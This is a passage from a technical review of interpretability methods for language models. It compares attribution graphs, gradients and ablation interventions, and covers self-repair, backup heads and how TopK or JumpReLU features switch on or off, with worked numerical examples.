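plus terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Here $p$ runs over features at the current position, $q$ runs over features at the other position, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. For "Aunt Sally", one would expect a large term for the pair "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". Ge and colleagues first trace the output back with attention fixed, then select the important attention scores, break them down in this way, and trace the features in the pairs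 back further. They can repeat this for attention in earlier layers.

Pair scores need to be adjusted before they can be compared with gradients. Gradient times activation gives each feature in a pair the full value of their product, so adding the two values counts the product twice, as in a gated MLP. A pair with a large score can also have no effect on the head's output if it adds the same amount to every position's attention score, because the softmax weights then stay the same. The pair's first-order contribution to the head's output is the sum over positions of its term at position $j$ times $p_j(v_j - o)$, where $p_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value vector at that position, and $o$ is the head's output.

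The number of feature pairs is another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per token position, which gives about 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions in each head. They also warn that the model may spread one attention behaviour over several heads, so explaining a single head could mislead.

### The Jacobian lens and averages over prompts

The Jacobian lens, from July 2026, uses a sensitivity averaged over many prompts. For one feature and one output, such an average is

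$$\bar{g}_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}\right].$$

When checking a general claim about a feature, such as that it usually raises the logit of "Austin", it may be better to average sensitivities than attributions. The weights of the linear probe in GPT-2, for example, carried some information about the direction of effects, but this information disappeared when Xie and Al-Moubayed multiplied the weights by distances from the baseline that averaged almost zero.

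An average over prompts cannot confirm or refute an edge in a graph for a single prompt. Suppose a feature's sensitivity is 2 on nine prompts and −3 on a tenth, where the context reverses its effect. The average is 1.5, so a graph that correctly gives −3 for the tenth prompt disagrees with the average in sign. Averaging absolute values, as Tiwari and colleagues did, prevents cancellation but discards the sign.

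The comparison is more useful if researchers also report how much the sensitivity varies across prompts. If the sensitivity has the same sign on 99% of prompts, a graph with the opposite sign is worth investigating, but the disagreement means little if the sensitivity is positive on only 60%. The average should include only prompts on which the feature is active, because the derivative along its decoder vector also exists where the feature is inactive and may be quite different there. Even then, the average doesn't include the feature's activation on the prompt being studied, so researchers can't use it to check the size of a contribution or explain why the feature became active.

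## Checking attributions and gradients against interventions

When a graph and a gradient give different results for a feature, a researcher can change the feature in the original model and measure how far the output moves. This measurement does not depend on the transcoder's slopes or on a linear approximation. However, it gives the effect of changing the feature by a particular finite amount, which is a different quantity from both the graph's attribution and the gradient.

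Whether an attribution graph or a gradient predicts better can depend on the intervention used to test them. Suppose a feature with activation $a$ affects the output through $y = a(3-a)$, and the factor $3-a$ comes from a part of the model that the graph holds constant, such as normalisation. At $a = 2$ the output is 2. The graph uses a slope of 1, the current value of $3-a$, and predicts that removing the feature will lower the output by 2. The true slope is $3-2a = -1$, so the gradient predicts a rise of 2. Removing the feature takes the output from 2 to 0, as the graph predicted. But raising the activation from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output by 0.11, which is close to the fall of 0.1 that the gradient predicts, while the graph predicts a rise of 0.1.

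### Ways of changing a feature

Zero ablation removes a feature. The researcher runs the model once and records the feature's activation, then runs it again and subtracts the feature's decoder vector, multiplied by that activation, from the MLP output at the feature's token position. Later layers respond to the change, and the researcher compares the model's output, or a later feature's activation, with the first run.

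Some experiments replace the model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them, so the reconstruction error also changes the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed control for this by using a baseline run that encodes and decodes the activations without editing them. The intervention should also cover the same token positions as the scores. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments, last-token attributions predicted the size of an intervention's effect better when they changed the features only at that token than at every token.

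Steering multiplies the activation by a factor or adds a fixed amount to it. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, and a factor of −1 reverses the feature's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues mostly used −1 or stronger, because setting features to zero often changed the output too little. They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only partly. On the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", a group of features for saying a word whose second letter is A had little effect at −1 but a clear effect at −5. Transcoder activations are never negative, so negative factors put the model into states that the feature never produces naturally.

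For cross-layer features, *constrained patching* avoids double counting in four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers, and add the change in the feature's contribution to the recorded MLP output of each layer in the range.
3. Rerun the model with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these new values and the attention patterns fixed at the recorded ones.
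4. Let the MLPs after the range respond, and measure the result.

*Iterative patching* lets features inside the range respond to the change too. After changing the first feature, the researcher recomputes the next layer's transcoder features from that layer's altered input, decodes them, and repeats this for each later layer in the range. The researcher then puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model.

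Suppose removing a feature lowers a logit by 1 directly and by another 2 through the next layer's MLP. Constrained patching over only the feature's own layer gives a drop of 3. If the patching range also includes the next layer, the drop is only 1, because that MLP's output is fixed. Iterative patching over both layers gives a drop of 4 if the transcoder's slope for the effect through the MLP is 1.5 times the true slope. Iterative patching therefore relies partly on the replacement model that the experiment is meant to test. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that its errors can cascade because it encodes and decodes repeatedly.

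On the acronym prompt, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and later. As they extended the range, the effect on the logit levelled off before layer 13 and then shrank. In their case studies, they chose the range that suppressed the logit most for each group of features, so the effects they report are the largest of several, which favours the graph.

### Three tests of attribution graphs

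Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether graph influence predicts how much a feature matters to the output. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature by constrained patching, using several layer ranges. They measured the change in the output probabilities by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and computed the log-log Pearson correlation between this divergence and three scores. Graph influence predicted the effects best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the logit and then its activation.

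For a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits, the KL divergence is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_p(\Delta z),$$

where the variance uses the model's probabilities $p$ as weights. Doubling a small effect therefore quadruples the divergence. A log-log correlation is a sensible choice because it ignores this exponent, but neither the divergence nor graph influence has a sign, so the test cannot show whether a feature pushes the output in the predicted direction. It also left out the most relevant rival, the activation times the full gradient. It shows that following indirect paths is worthwhile, and leaves open whether a graph predicts ablations better than a gradient does.

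The second test measured how features affect each other. On 20 prompts, they again ablated every feature, this time fixing MLP outputs in the feature's own layer and the next two. They divided each later feature's change in activation by its original activation and took the absolute value, since influence is unsigned. This relative change had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the ablated feature's graph influence on the later feature. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

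The Spearman correlation of 0.72 combines pairs that test different things, because the choice of range determines which effects reach the target. If the target lies inside the range, the intervention transmits only the direct effect, while graph influence also counts paths through the features in between. Targets after the range receive both direct and indirect effects. The correlation also compares only ranks, so it doesn't measure whether effect sizes agree.

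For the third test, they compared the whole local replacement model with the original. They changed the residual stream at one token position by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction, or altering an earlier feature. They made the same change in both models, with attention patterns frozen, and subtracted the unperturbed activations at each later layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two models' resulting changes was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4.

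A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies a squared error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. An error of 0.4 is close to that minimum, so after one layer the error is mostly in direction and the overall size is about right. Over more layers, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes could become very inaccurate. Larger transcoders were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities.

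The missing normalisation denominators, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect are the cause, would distort the size of a response before its direction. A real denominator grows when a perturbation lengthens the residual stream, which shrinks everything the next layer reads. Suppose the stream has length 3 and the perturbation adds a vector of length 4 at a right angle to it, for a new length of 5. The real denominator is the new length, which makes the added part 4/5. A frozen denominator keeps the old length, which makes it 4/3. Freezing therefore overstates the added part by a factor of 1.67 but leaves its direction unchanged. If this overstatement compounded over five consecutive layers, the response would be about 13 times too large.

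### Direct effects and knock-on effects

Frozen attention nearly guarantees that an intervention will confirm a direct edge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether the graph predicts knock-on effects, which pass through a further feature. Comparing total effects can hide a failure on this test. Suppose the graph predicts that removing feature A will lower feature C by 2 directly and by 1 through feature B. The measured drop is 1.5, which looks like fair agreement with the predicted total of 3. Subtracting the direct effect of 2 from both leaves a predicted knock-on drop of 1 and a measured rise of 0.5, so the graph has the wrong sign for the only uncertain part. Researchers could report correlations after this subtraction, which would remove the agreement that the method nearly guarantees.

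Case studies can supply more specific predictions. For the problem 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the rest of the last-digit pathway and left the approximate-size pathway mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The interventions therefore support the separation into two pathways better than they support this explanation of the arithmetic.

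An absent effect can also be informative. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model appears to combine features for the player with features for sport along parallel paths. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the paths are parallel.

### Image generators

*DifFRACT* ran a similar test in the image generator FLUX.1, using per-layer transcoders and letting attention change in response to each intervention. In each of 86 graphs from the paper's case studies, the researchers selected the 30 features with the greatest total influence on other features. They removed each feature in turn from the original model, at a single position, and measured the change in the pre-activations of the other 29, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph.

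| Graphs | Mean Spearman (range) | Mean Pearson (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 with image targets | 0.676 (0.346 to 0.895) | 0.769 (0.610 to 0.910) |
| 35 with text targets | 0.545 (0.323 to 0.730) | 0.744 (0.368 to 0.931) |

The Pearson correlations are higher because the graphs accurately predicted the few pairs with large influence. They were worse at ranking weaker pairs, where real effects often differed by a factor of ten or more between pairs with about the same predicted influence. This scatter was widest in the text graphs.

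Some of the scatter may come from a difference in units. Graph influence is a share of the target's total input, but *DifFRACT* measured effects as raw changes in pre-activation. A source with a 10% share would change a target by 10 if the target's total input were 100, but by 1 if it were 10. Dividing each effect by the target's total input, much as the language-model test divided by the original activation, would remove this difference. Extra computation helped only slightly. On 30 targets, increasing the number of backward passes per graph from 500 to 1,500 raised the mean Spearman correlation from 0.658 to 0.691.

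### Matched random controls

A large intervention can disrupt a model no matter which features it changes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, controlled for this by repeating their interventions with random features. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. For each pair of prompts, they suppressed groups of features related to one answer, amplified the groups related to another, and checked whether the model switched to the second answer.

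Each pair had three random sets, drawn from outside all the groups related to the questions. Each random set had the same number of features in every layer as the set it was matched to. Both the labelled and the random interventions could use the best result from a search over strengths.

| Subject of the questions | Labelled features: answers switched | Random features: answers switched |
|---|---|---|
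| US state capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% |

However, in three of the four subjects, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled sets did. A fall in the original answer's logit is therefore poor evidence that an intervention has acted on the right mechanism, and much weaker evidence than a switch to a particular predicted answer.

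A second control chose the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their meaning, until their combined influence matched that of the labelled features. It switched only 4.2% of answers on state capitals, so high graph influence was not enough either. These experiments did not freeze attention, so the guarantee that holds under frozen attention does not explain their success. But they tested groups of features at large strengths, so they give little information about whether individual edge weights are the right size.

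To test individual attributions, a researcher could ablate the graph's top features and compare the effect with that of ablating random active features from the same layer whose contributions to the MLP output have a similar length. If the top features have no larger effect, their attributions add nothing to what the size of the change already predicts.

### Self-repair

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because later components may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this self-repair when ablating whole attention layers: another layer made up for part of the missing contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for individual attention heads, on general text and in several families of models. They define it as

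$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The amount varied greatly from token to token. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the result of ablation, and sometimes the logit rose after ablation. A graph can therefore describe a component's direct contribution correctly and still correlate poorly with ablation results.

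Rushing and Nanda estimate that the final normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. If a head acts only through the final residual stream, ablating it changes the logit by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation denominators before and after. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, which makes $S'$ smaller and amplifies everything that remains. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. An attribution graph freezes the denominator and predicts −0.5. The full gradient includes the rescaling to first order and predicts about −0.2.

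This part of self-repair depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda compared replacing it with zeros, with the head's average output and with its output on unrelated text. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, replacing the output with zeros lowered the denominator on 100% of tokens, compared with 98.75% for the average output and about 91% for the output on unrelated text.

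Other compensation comes from MLP neurons that cancel part of what an earlier component writes. When the component disappears, so does the cancellation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition is already present in the intact model. They studied true-or-false judgements in four language models, and varied the signal in one or two key neurons continuously between its value on a statement and its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A later component's contribution to the verdict followed

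$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

where the dose $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal signal, −1 at the opposite one and 0 halfway between, and $c$ is the contribution at the halfway point. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the key neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at intermediate ones well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), but the response flattened at doses beyond −1.

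A gradient can detect this kind of compensation because the opposing path has a nonzero slope even before any ablation. An attribution graph can also show it through signed indirect paths, if the transcoder has learned the right features, but a direct edge does not include it.

The dose also shows why zero ablation can be hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which reverses the neuron's signal and doubles its size. On the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it.

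Neither a gradient nor a graph can detect a backup that is completely dormant. Suppose the output is $\max(p, b)$, with a primary component at $p = 2$ and a backup at $b = 1$. The derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, and removing $b$ alone changes nothing, just as if $b$ were irrelevant. The derivative with respect to $p$ is 1, so the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 2 when $p$ is removed. It falls by only 1, because the backup takes over.

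In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that activations, derivatives and single ablations can all fail to identify such a backup. Their main example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowers that name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

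The best gradient-based score from the intact model ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 66.5% of the time (chance is 50%). When Gong and colleagues instead ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the three main heads were removed, the figure rose to 94.1%. Removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave only about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing. The difference between a gradient method's scores before and after removing the three main heads reached 93.8%. Gradients could therefore find the backups, but only when some of them were computed with the main heads already removed.

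### Shrinking the intervention

A disagreement at full ablation may come from a wrong slope or from curvature. Smaller interventions distinguish the two. Let $y(a)$ be the output when the feature has activation $a$. Multiply the activation by a factor $\alpha$, and divide the change in the output by the change in the activation:

$$R(\alpha) = \frac{y(\alpha a) - y(a)}{(\alpha - 1)\,a} = g + \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha-1)\,a\,h + \dots$$

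Here $g$ is the derivative at the original activation and $h$ is the second derivative. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the curvature term disappears and $R$ approaches $g$, so any remaining gap between $R$ and the graph's sensitivity means that the graph has a different slope from the model. If the gap closes instead, it was due to curvature.

The table applies this to three outputs at $a = 2$. In each case, the graph's sensitivity is 1.

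| Factor $\alpha$ | $y = a(3-a)$ | $y = a/2$ | $y = \max(a, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.5 | 1 |

Full ablation gives the same result, 0.5, for the second and third outputs. Shrinking the intervention shows that the graph has the wrong slope for the second output but the right slope for the third, where a backup compensates for larger changes. For the first output, full ablation agrees with the graph even though the graph's slope and the output's slope have opposite signs.

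A remaining gap can come from what the graph freezes by design. To rule this out, one can repeat the small interventions with attention patterns and normalisation denominators held at their recorded values. If the factor $3-a$ in the first output came from normalisation, $R$ would then be 1 at every size, and the graph would pass. If the gap persisted, the transcoder's slopes would be the cause.

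Li scaled SAE features by 0, 0.5 and 0.9 and predicted the response of the next layer's features from the exact Jacobian of the block between them. Using the exact Jacobian rules out a slope error, so the prediction error should shrink as the factor approaches 1, and it was small at 0.9. Part of the improvement came from fewer interventions switching features on or off. Across five pairs of SAEs, the share that did so fell from 74–89% at a factor of 0 to 19–25% at 0.9.

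As with any finite difference, rounding limits how small the intervention can be. If a feature contributes 0.5 to a logit of about 15, multiplying the feature by 0.9 changes the logit by 0.05, which is less than the gap of 0.0625 between neighbouring bfloat16 values of that size.

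## Small changes that switch features on or off

An intervention can switch some features off and others on. Attribution graphs and gradients both describe the model before the intervention, so neither predicts these changes, even when every slope is right.

### Selection rules

A selection rule determines which features of an SAE or transcoder are active. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all leave the pre-activations of active features unchanged and set the rest to zero, but TopK also allows at most $k$ features to be active at once.

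| Rule | A feature is active if its pre-activation is | Activation just after switching on |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Above zero | Close to zero |
| JumpReLU | Above the feature's own learned threshold | About the threshold |
| TopK | Positive and among the $k$ largest | About the $k$th largest pre-activation |

With ReLU, a feature's activation changes slope at zero but stays continuous, so ignoring a small crossing causes little error. With JumpReLU and TopK, the activation jumps when the feature switches on or off, and the derivative on either side does not capture the jump. TopK keeps only the k largest pre-activations, so a feature can also switch off because another feature's pre-activation rose.

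For example, a TopK SAE might keep two of its four features. If a researcher removes a previous-layer feature with an activation of 2, each pre-activation changes by −2 times its derivative with respect to that feature.

| Feature | Derivative | Pre-activation, before → after | True activation, before → after | Predicted activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5 → 4.8 | 5 → 4.8 | 4.8 |
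| B | 0.1 | 3 → 2.8 | 3 → 0 | 2.8 |
| C | −0.05 | 2.9 → 3.0 | 0 → 3.0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 |

No pre-activation moves by more than 0.2, but two activations move by 3. The prediction in the last column uses the correct derivatives and keeps A and B as the active features. Its relative error is 97%, hardly better than the 100% from predicting no change. A JumpReLU rule with a threshold of 2.95 for every feature would give the same result. With ReLU, all four features would stay active and the prediction would be exact.

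### Margins and reselection

Li measured how often this happens in real SAEs. A feature's margin is the distance its pre-activation must move, with all others held fixed, before the feature switches on or off. If $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$th largest pre-activation, the margin of feature $j$ under TopK is

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} h_j - \max(h_{(k+1)},\,0) & \text{if } j \text{ is active,}\\ h_j - \max(h_{(k)},\,0) & \text{if } j \text{ is inactive.}\end{cases}$$

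In the example, B has a margin of 0.1 and C has a margin of −0.1. They can swap places even if neither moves by 0.1, because both can move at once. Scaling the earlier feature by 0.6 lowers B by 0.08 and raises C by 0.04, and this combined change of 0.12 is enough to swap them.

The experiments used pairs of SAEs trained on the residual stream at neighbouring layers of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Five public pairs and eight pairs that Li trained used TopK, and one public pair used ReLU. The public TopK SAEs have 32,768 features and keep 16 or 32 of them active at each token position. Li took one token position from each of 512 sequences of held-out text, scaled every active feature at that position by 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and recomputed the next layer's features exactly.

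Li then compared two predictions. Let $a$ and $h$ be the next layer's activations and pre-activations before the intervention, $\widehat{\Delta h}$ the change in pre-activations predicted from derivatives, and $P$ a mask that keeps only the features that were active before. The predictions are

$$\hat{a}^{\text{standard}} = a + P\,\widehat{\Delta h}, \qquad \hat{a}^{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(h + \widehat{\Delta h}\big).$$

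The standard graph keeps the original selection, while the margin graph updates every pre-activation and then selects again. In the example, the margin graph is exactly right.

Both graphs use the ordinary Jacobian of the transformer block between the two layers. Attention weights, normalisation and the MLP can therefore all respond at the chosen position, and only the information from earlier positions is fixed. This means the standard graph's errors here cannot come from freezing or replacing parts of the model, as the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* do.

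On the public TopK pairs, removing a feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. The table gives the median relative error of each prediction, first for the standard graph and then for the margin graph.

| SAE pair | Scaled by 0 | Scaled by 0.5 | Scaled by 0.9 |
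|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 / 0.121 | 0.702 / 0.042 | 0.017 / 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 / 0.073 | 0.612 / 0.036 | 0.013 / 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 / 0.106 | 0.780 / 0.036 | 0.020 / 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 / 0.032 | 0.759 / 0.016 | 0.007 / 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 / 0.128 | 0.781 / 0.039 | 0.018 / 0.010 |
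| Same model and layers, ReLU | 0.075 / 0.022 | 0.027 / 0.011 | 0.003 / 0.002 |
| Li's own SAEs | 0.842 / 0.050 | 0.866 / 0.020 | 0.012 / 0.006 |

The low errors at a factor of 0.9 are partly an effect of taking the median. At most a quarter of those interventions on the public TopK pairs changed which features were selected, so the median reflects an intervention that switched no features on or off. At 0.5, more than half changed the selection, and the standard graph's error was nearly as large as at 0 on most pairs. When a feature switches on or off, its activation jumps by about the size of the cutoff, even if the intervention is small.

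On the ReLU pair, removing a feature pushed at least one other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The ReLU SAEs were also trained with a different library and on a different amount of data, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Li did not test JumpReLU SAEs. Selection changes could be less frequent in the JumpReLU transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues than with TopK, because JumpReLU does not fix the number of active features.

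A control shows that the margin graph's accuracy depends on the second selection. When Li updated every pre-activation but kept the old cutoff, the median error over all three factors on the first pair was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph and 0.564 for the standard graph. The cutoff is itself one of the pre-activations, so it changes too. Closeness to the cutoff was also not enough to predict which features would switch on. Given the correct number of these features, ranking by margin alone found 43% of them, ranking by predicted change alone found 3%, and the margin graph's ranking found 85%.

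### When reselection is exact

Li proves that the margin graph makes no error if the block is affine along the intervention. This means that its output moves in a straight line, at a constant rate, as the intervention $v$ grows from nothing to full size:

$$f(x + tv) = f(x) + t\,Jv \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

At $t=1$ the block's output has changed by exactly $Jv$. Pre-activations are an affine function of that output, so the predicted ones are exact. Applying the selection rule to them gives the exact activations, provided there are no ties. The jumps do not invalidate this proof because the margin graph applies the rule without differentiating it.

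The standard graph has no such guarantee. Even on an affine block, its relative error is at least the square root of the share of the squared change that comes from features switching on. If that share is one third, as is typical for the public TopK pairs, the error is at least 58%.

Real blocks are curved, so predicted pre-activations have some error, and a feature near the cutoff can be predicted active when it is inactive, or the reverse. Li derived how large a predicted margin must be to rule out such a mistake, and tested the rule with an estimate of the curvature. For interventions on single features, 59% to 87% of the predicted states passed, and none of those was wrong. Most of the states that passed belong to inactive features far below the cutoff. Among features predicted to be active, only 32% to 57% passed.

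Better slopes hardly reduced the error without reselection. On the first Pythia-70M pair, recomputing the attention weights exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do, lowered the standard graph's error over the three factors only from 0.564 to 0.552. With reselection, the same correction lowered the error to 0.024, and integrated gradients with five points lowered it to 0.00003. Zhang and Wang had found errors of up to 41% with integrated gradients, but they measured across many layers. Li's result is for one block in double precision, so it shows only that the method can be almost exact over a short path.

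Larger interventions are harder to predict. When Li removed all 16 active features together on the same pair, the margin graph had an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients with reselection had an error of 0.124. Researchers who only want the new activations can usually get them faster by rerunning the block. On an A100 processor, 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds by rerunning and 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph.

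### Crowded cutoffs

A feature's margin also predicts whether it stays active when the wording changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased sentences and checked whether the TopK features active on the original stayed active. In GPT-2, features nearest the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the probability that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497. The share of examples with a gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff also rose, from 10% to 54%. An SAE chosen for its low reconstruction error may therefore be a poor basis for predicting which features an intervention will switch on or off. These rates do not carry over to interventions on one feature, though, because a paraphrase changes the whole input.

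Random noise can also switch features on or off. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that adding noise before a TopK rule destroys reconstruction because it changes which features are active.

### Better features, worse outputs

Li's predictions of the model's output did not become more accurate when the predicted activations did. The test used subject-verb agreement and the first Pythia-70M pair. Li scaled one feature at layer 3 and patched the predicted layer-4 activations into the model. Li then compared the resulting change in the logit difference between the two verb forms with the true change. The averages cover 4,893 interventions whose true effect was at least 0.034 logits.

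| Activations patched into the model | Mean error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's prediction plus random inactive features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

Even the exact activations did worse than predicting no change, so the margin graph's errors cannot be the main problem. The patch leaves out the change in the reconstruction residual, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reproduce, because Li kept it at its value from before the intervention.

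In the four-feature example, suppose each feature reads and writes one entry of the activation vector. Before the removal, the vector is (5, 3, 2.9, 1). The SAE reconstructs (5, 3, 0, 0), and the residual is (0, 0, 2.9, 1). After the removal, the true vector is (4.8, 2.8, 3.0, 1), the reconstruction is (4.8, 0, 3.0, 0), and the residual is (0, 2.8, 0, 1). B has moved from the reconstruction into the residual, and C has moved the other way.

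Combining the exact new activations with the old residual gives (4.8, 0, 5.9, 1), which omits B and counts C twice. Combining the standard graph's activations with the old residual gives (4.8, 2.8, 2.9, 1), which is almost the true vector because the graph's error about which features are active cancels the error from holding the residual fixed.

The imbalance was smaller in the real SAEs. On the public TopK pairs, the part of the reconstruction due to features switching on or off typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation vector, and the residual's change cancelled the excess. The output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but the cancellation appeared on all five public TopK pairs.

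The residual matters over longer paths too. Li predicted features two layers ahead by converting the predicted change at the middle layer into features and back. The median error was 0.884 with the standard graph, 0.999 with the margin graph, and 0.996 even with the exact middle activations. Taking one derivative through both blocks, without converting to features in between, reduced the median error to 0.053.

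Transcoder graphs hold their error nodes fixed in the same way, and their indirect paths run only through features. They should lose less than Li's chains did, because an effect can also travel along the residual stream without passing through a transcoder. But when researchers perturb a local replacement model, its features can switch on or off while its error terms stay constant. This may contribute to the inaccurate effect sizes that Ameisen and colleagues attribute to normalisation, although Li's experiments did not test transcoders.

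### Perfect agreement with a shared error

The standard graph agrees perfectly with the block's gradient by definition, yet it predicted the next layer's features poorly after a feature was removed. Agreement with a gradient therefore cannot support a claim such as "removing feature A switches off feature B".

This limitation concerns claims about features. The original model contains no TopK or JumpReLU rule, so the gradient of its logits does not omit any jumps of this kind. For effects between features, researchers can avoid the jumps by comparing predicted and measured pre-activations, as *DifFRACT* did. Activations are harder to interpret because if an ablation switches a later feature off, the relative change in its activation is exactly 1, no matter how far its pre-activation falls.

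Shrinking the intervention helps to identify a selection change. In the example, B's activation is predicted to fall by 0.1 per unit removed from the earlier feature. The measured fall per unit is 1.5 at a factor of 0, 3.75 at 0.6 and 0.1 at 0.9. The gap between prediction and measurement grows as the intervention shrinks, then disappears once the intervention is small enough for B to stay active. A gap caused by gentle curvature would shrink steadily.

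Margins can also make two graphs look more different than they are. Li trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting weights and rewrote one SAE's graph in terms of the other's features. The rewritten graph reproduced 85% of the original's squared size with all of the other SAE's features, but only 47% with just the active ones. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop.

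### Inactive and suppressed features

Some features matter because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and familiar questions suppress "can't answer" features. When the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the attribution graph does not show inactive features by default.

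Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +8 from features of the question and −10 from a known-person feature. Its pre-activation is −2, so it is off and its attribution to the output is zero. The known-person feature also gets no attribution for keeping it off, because an inactive feature has a slope of zero, which blocks every path through it. Removing the known-person feature would raise the "can't answer" feature's pre-activation to +8 and could turn the answer into a refusal. A gradient in the original model can also miss this effect if the neurons involved are in a flat part of their activation function.

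Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph as a target, and its incoming edges then show what suppresses it. Choosing that feature from tens of millions is difficult. To narrow the choice, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and considered only features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. This works when a researcher already suspects which contrast matters, so the graph loses some of its value for open-ended exploration.

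They also suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Li's method could reduce the computation needed, because one derivative calculation per active feature predicts the new pre-activations of all inactive features. On the public TopK pairs, 80% to 90% of the features that the margin graph predicted would switch on did so. But the search would miss a feature with two strong suppressors. If a second feature also contributed −10 in the example, the pre-activation would be −12, and removing either suppressor would leave it at −2. A contrasting prompt on which both suppressors are inactive could still reveal the feature.

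A suppressor is easier to find when it is active, because it can appear in the graph with negative edges. *DifFRACT* describes a feature that seems to suppress cat features when the prompt asks for a dog. Switching the image between concepts required changing both the features that were present and those that suppressed the alternative.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that if one feature consistently prevents another from activating, the two are rarely active together, so a filter based on co-occurrence would discard the connection between them.
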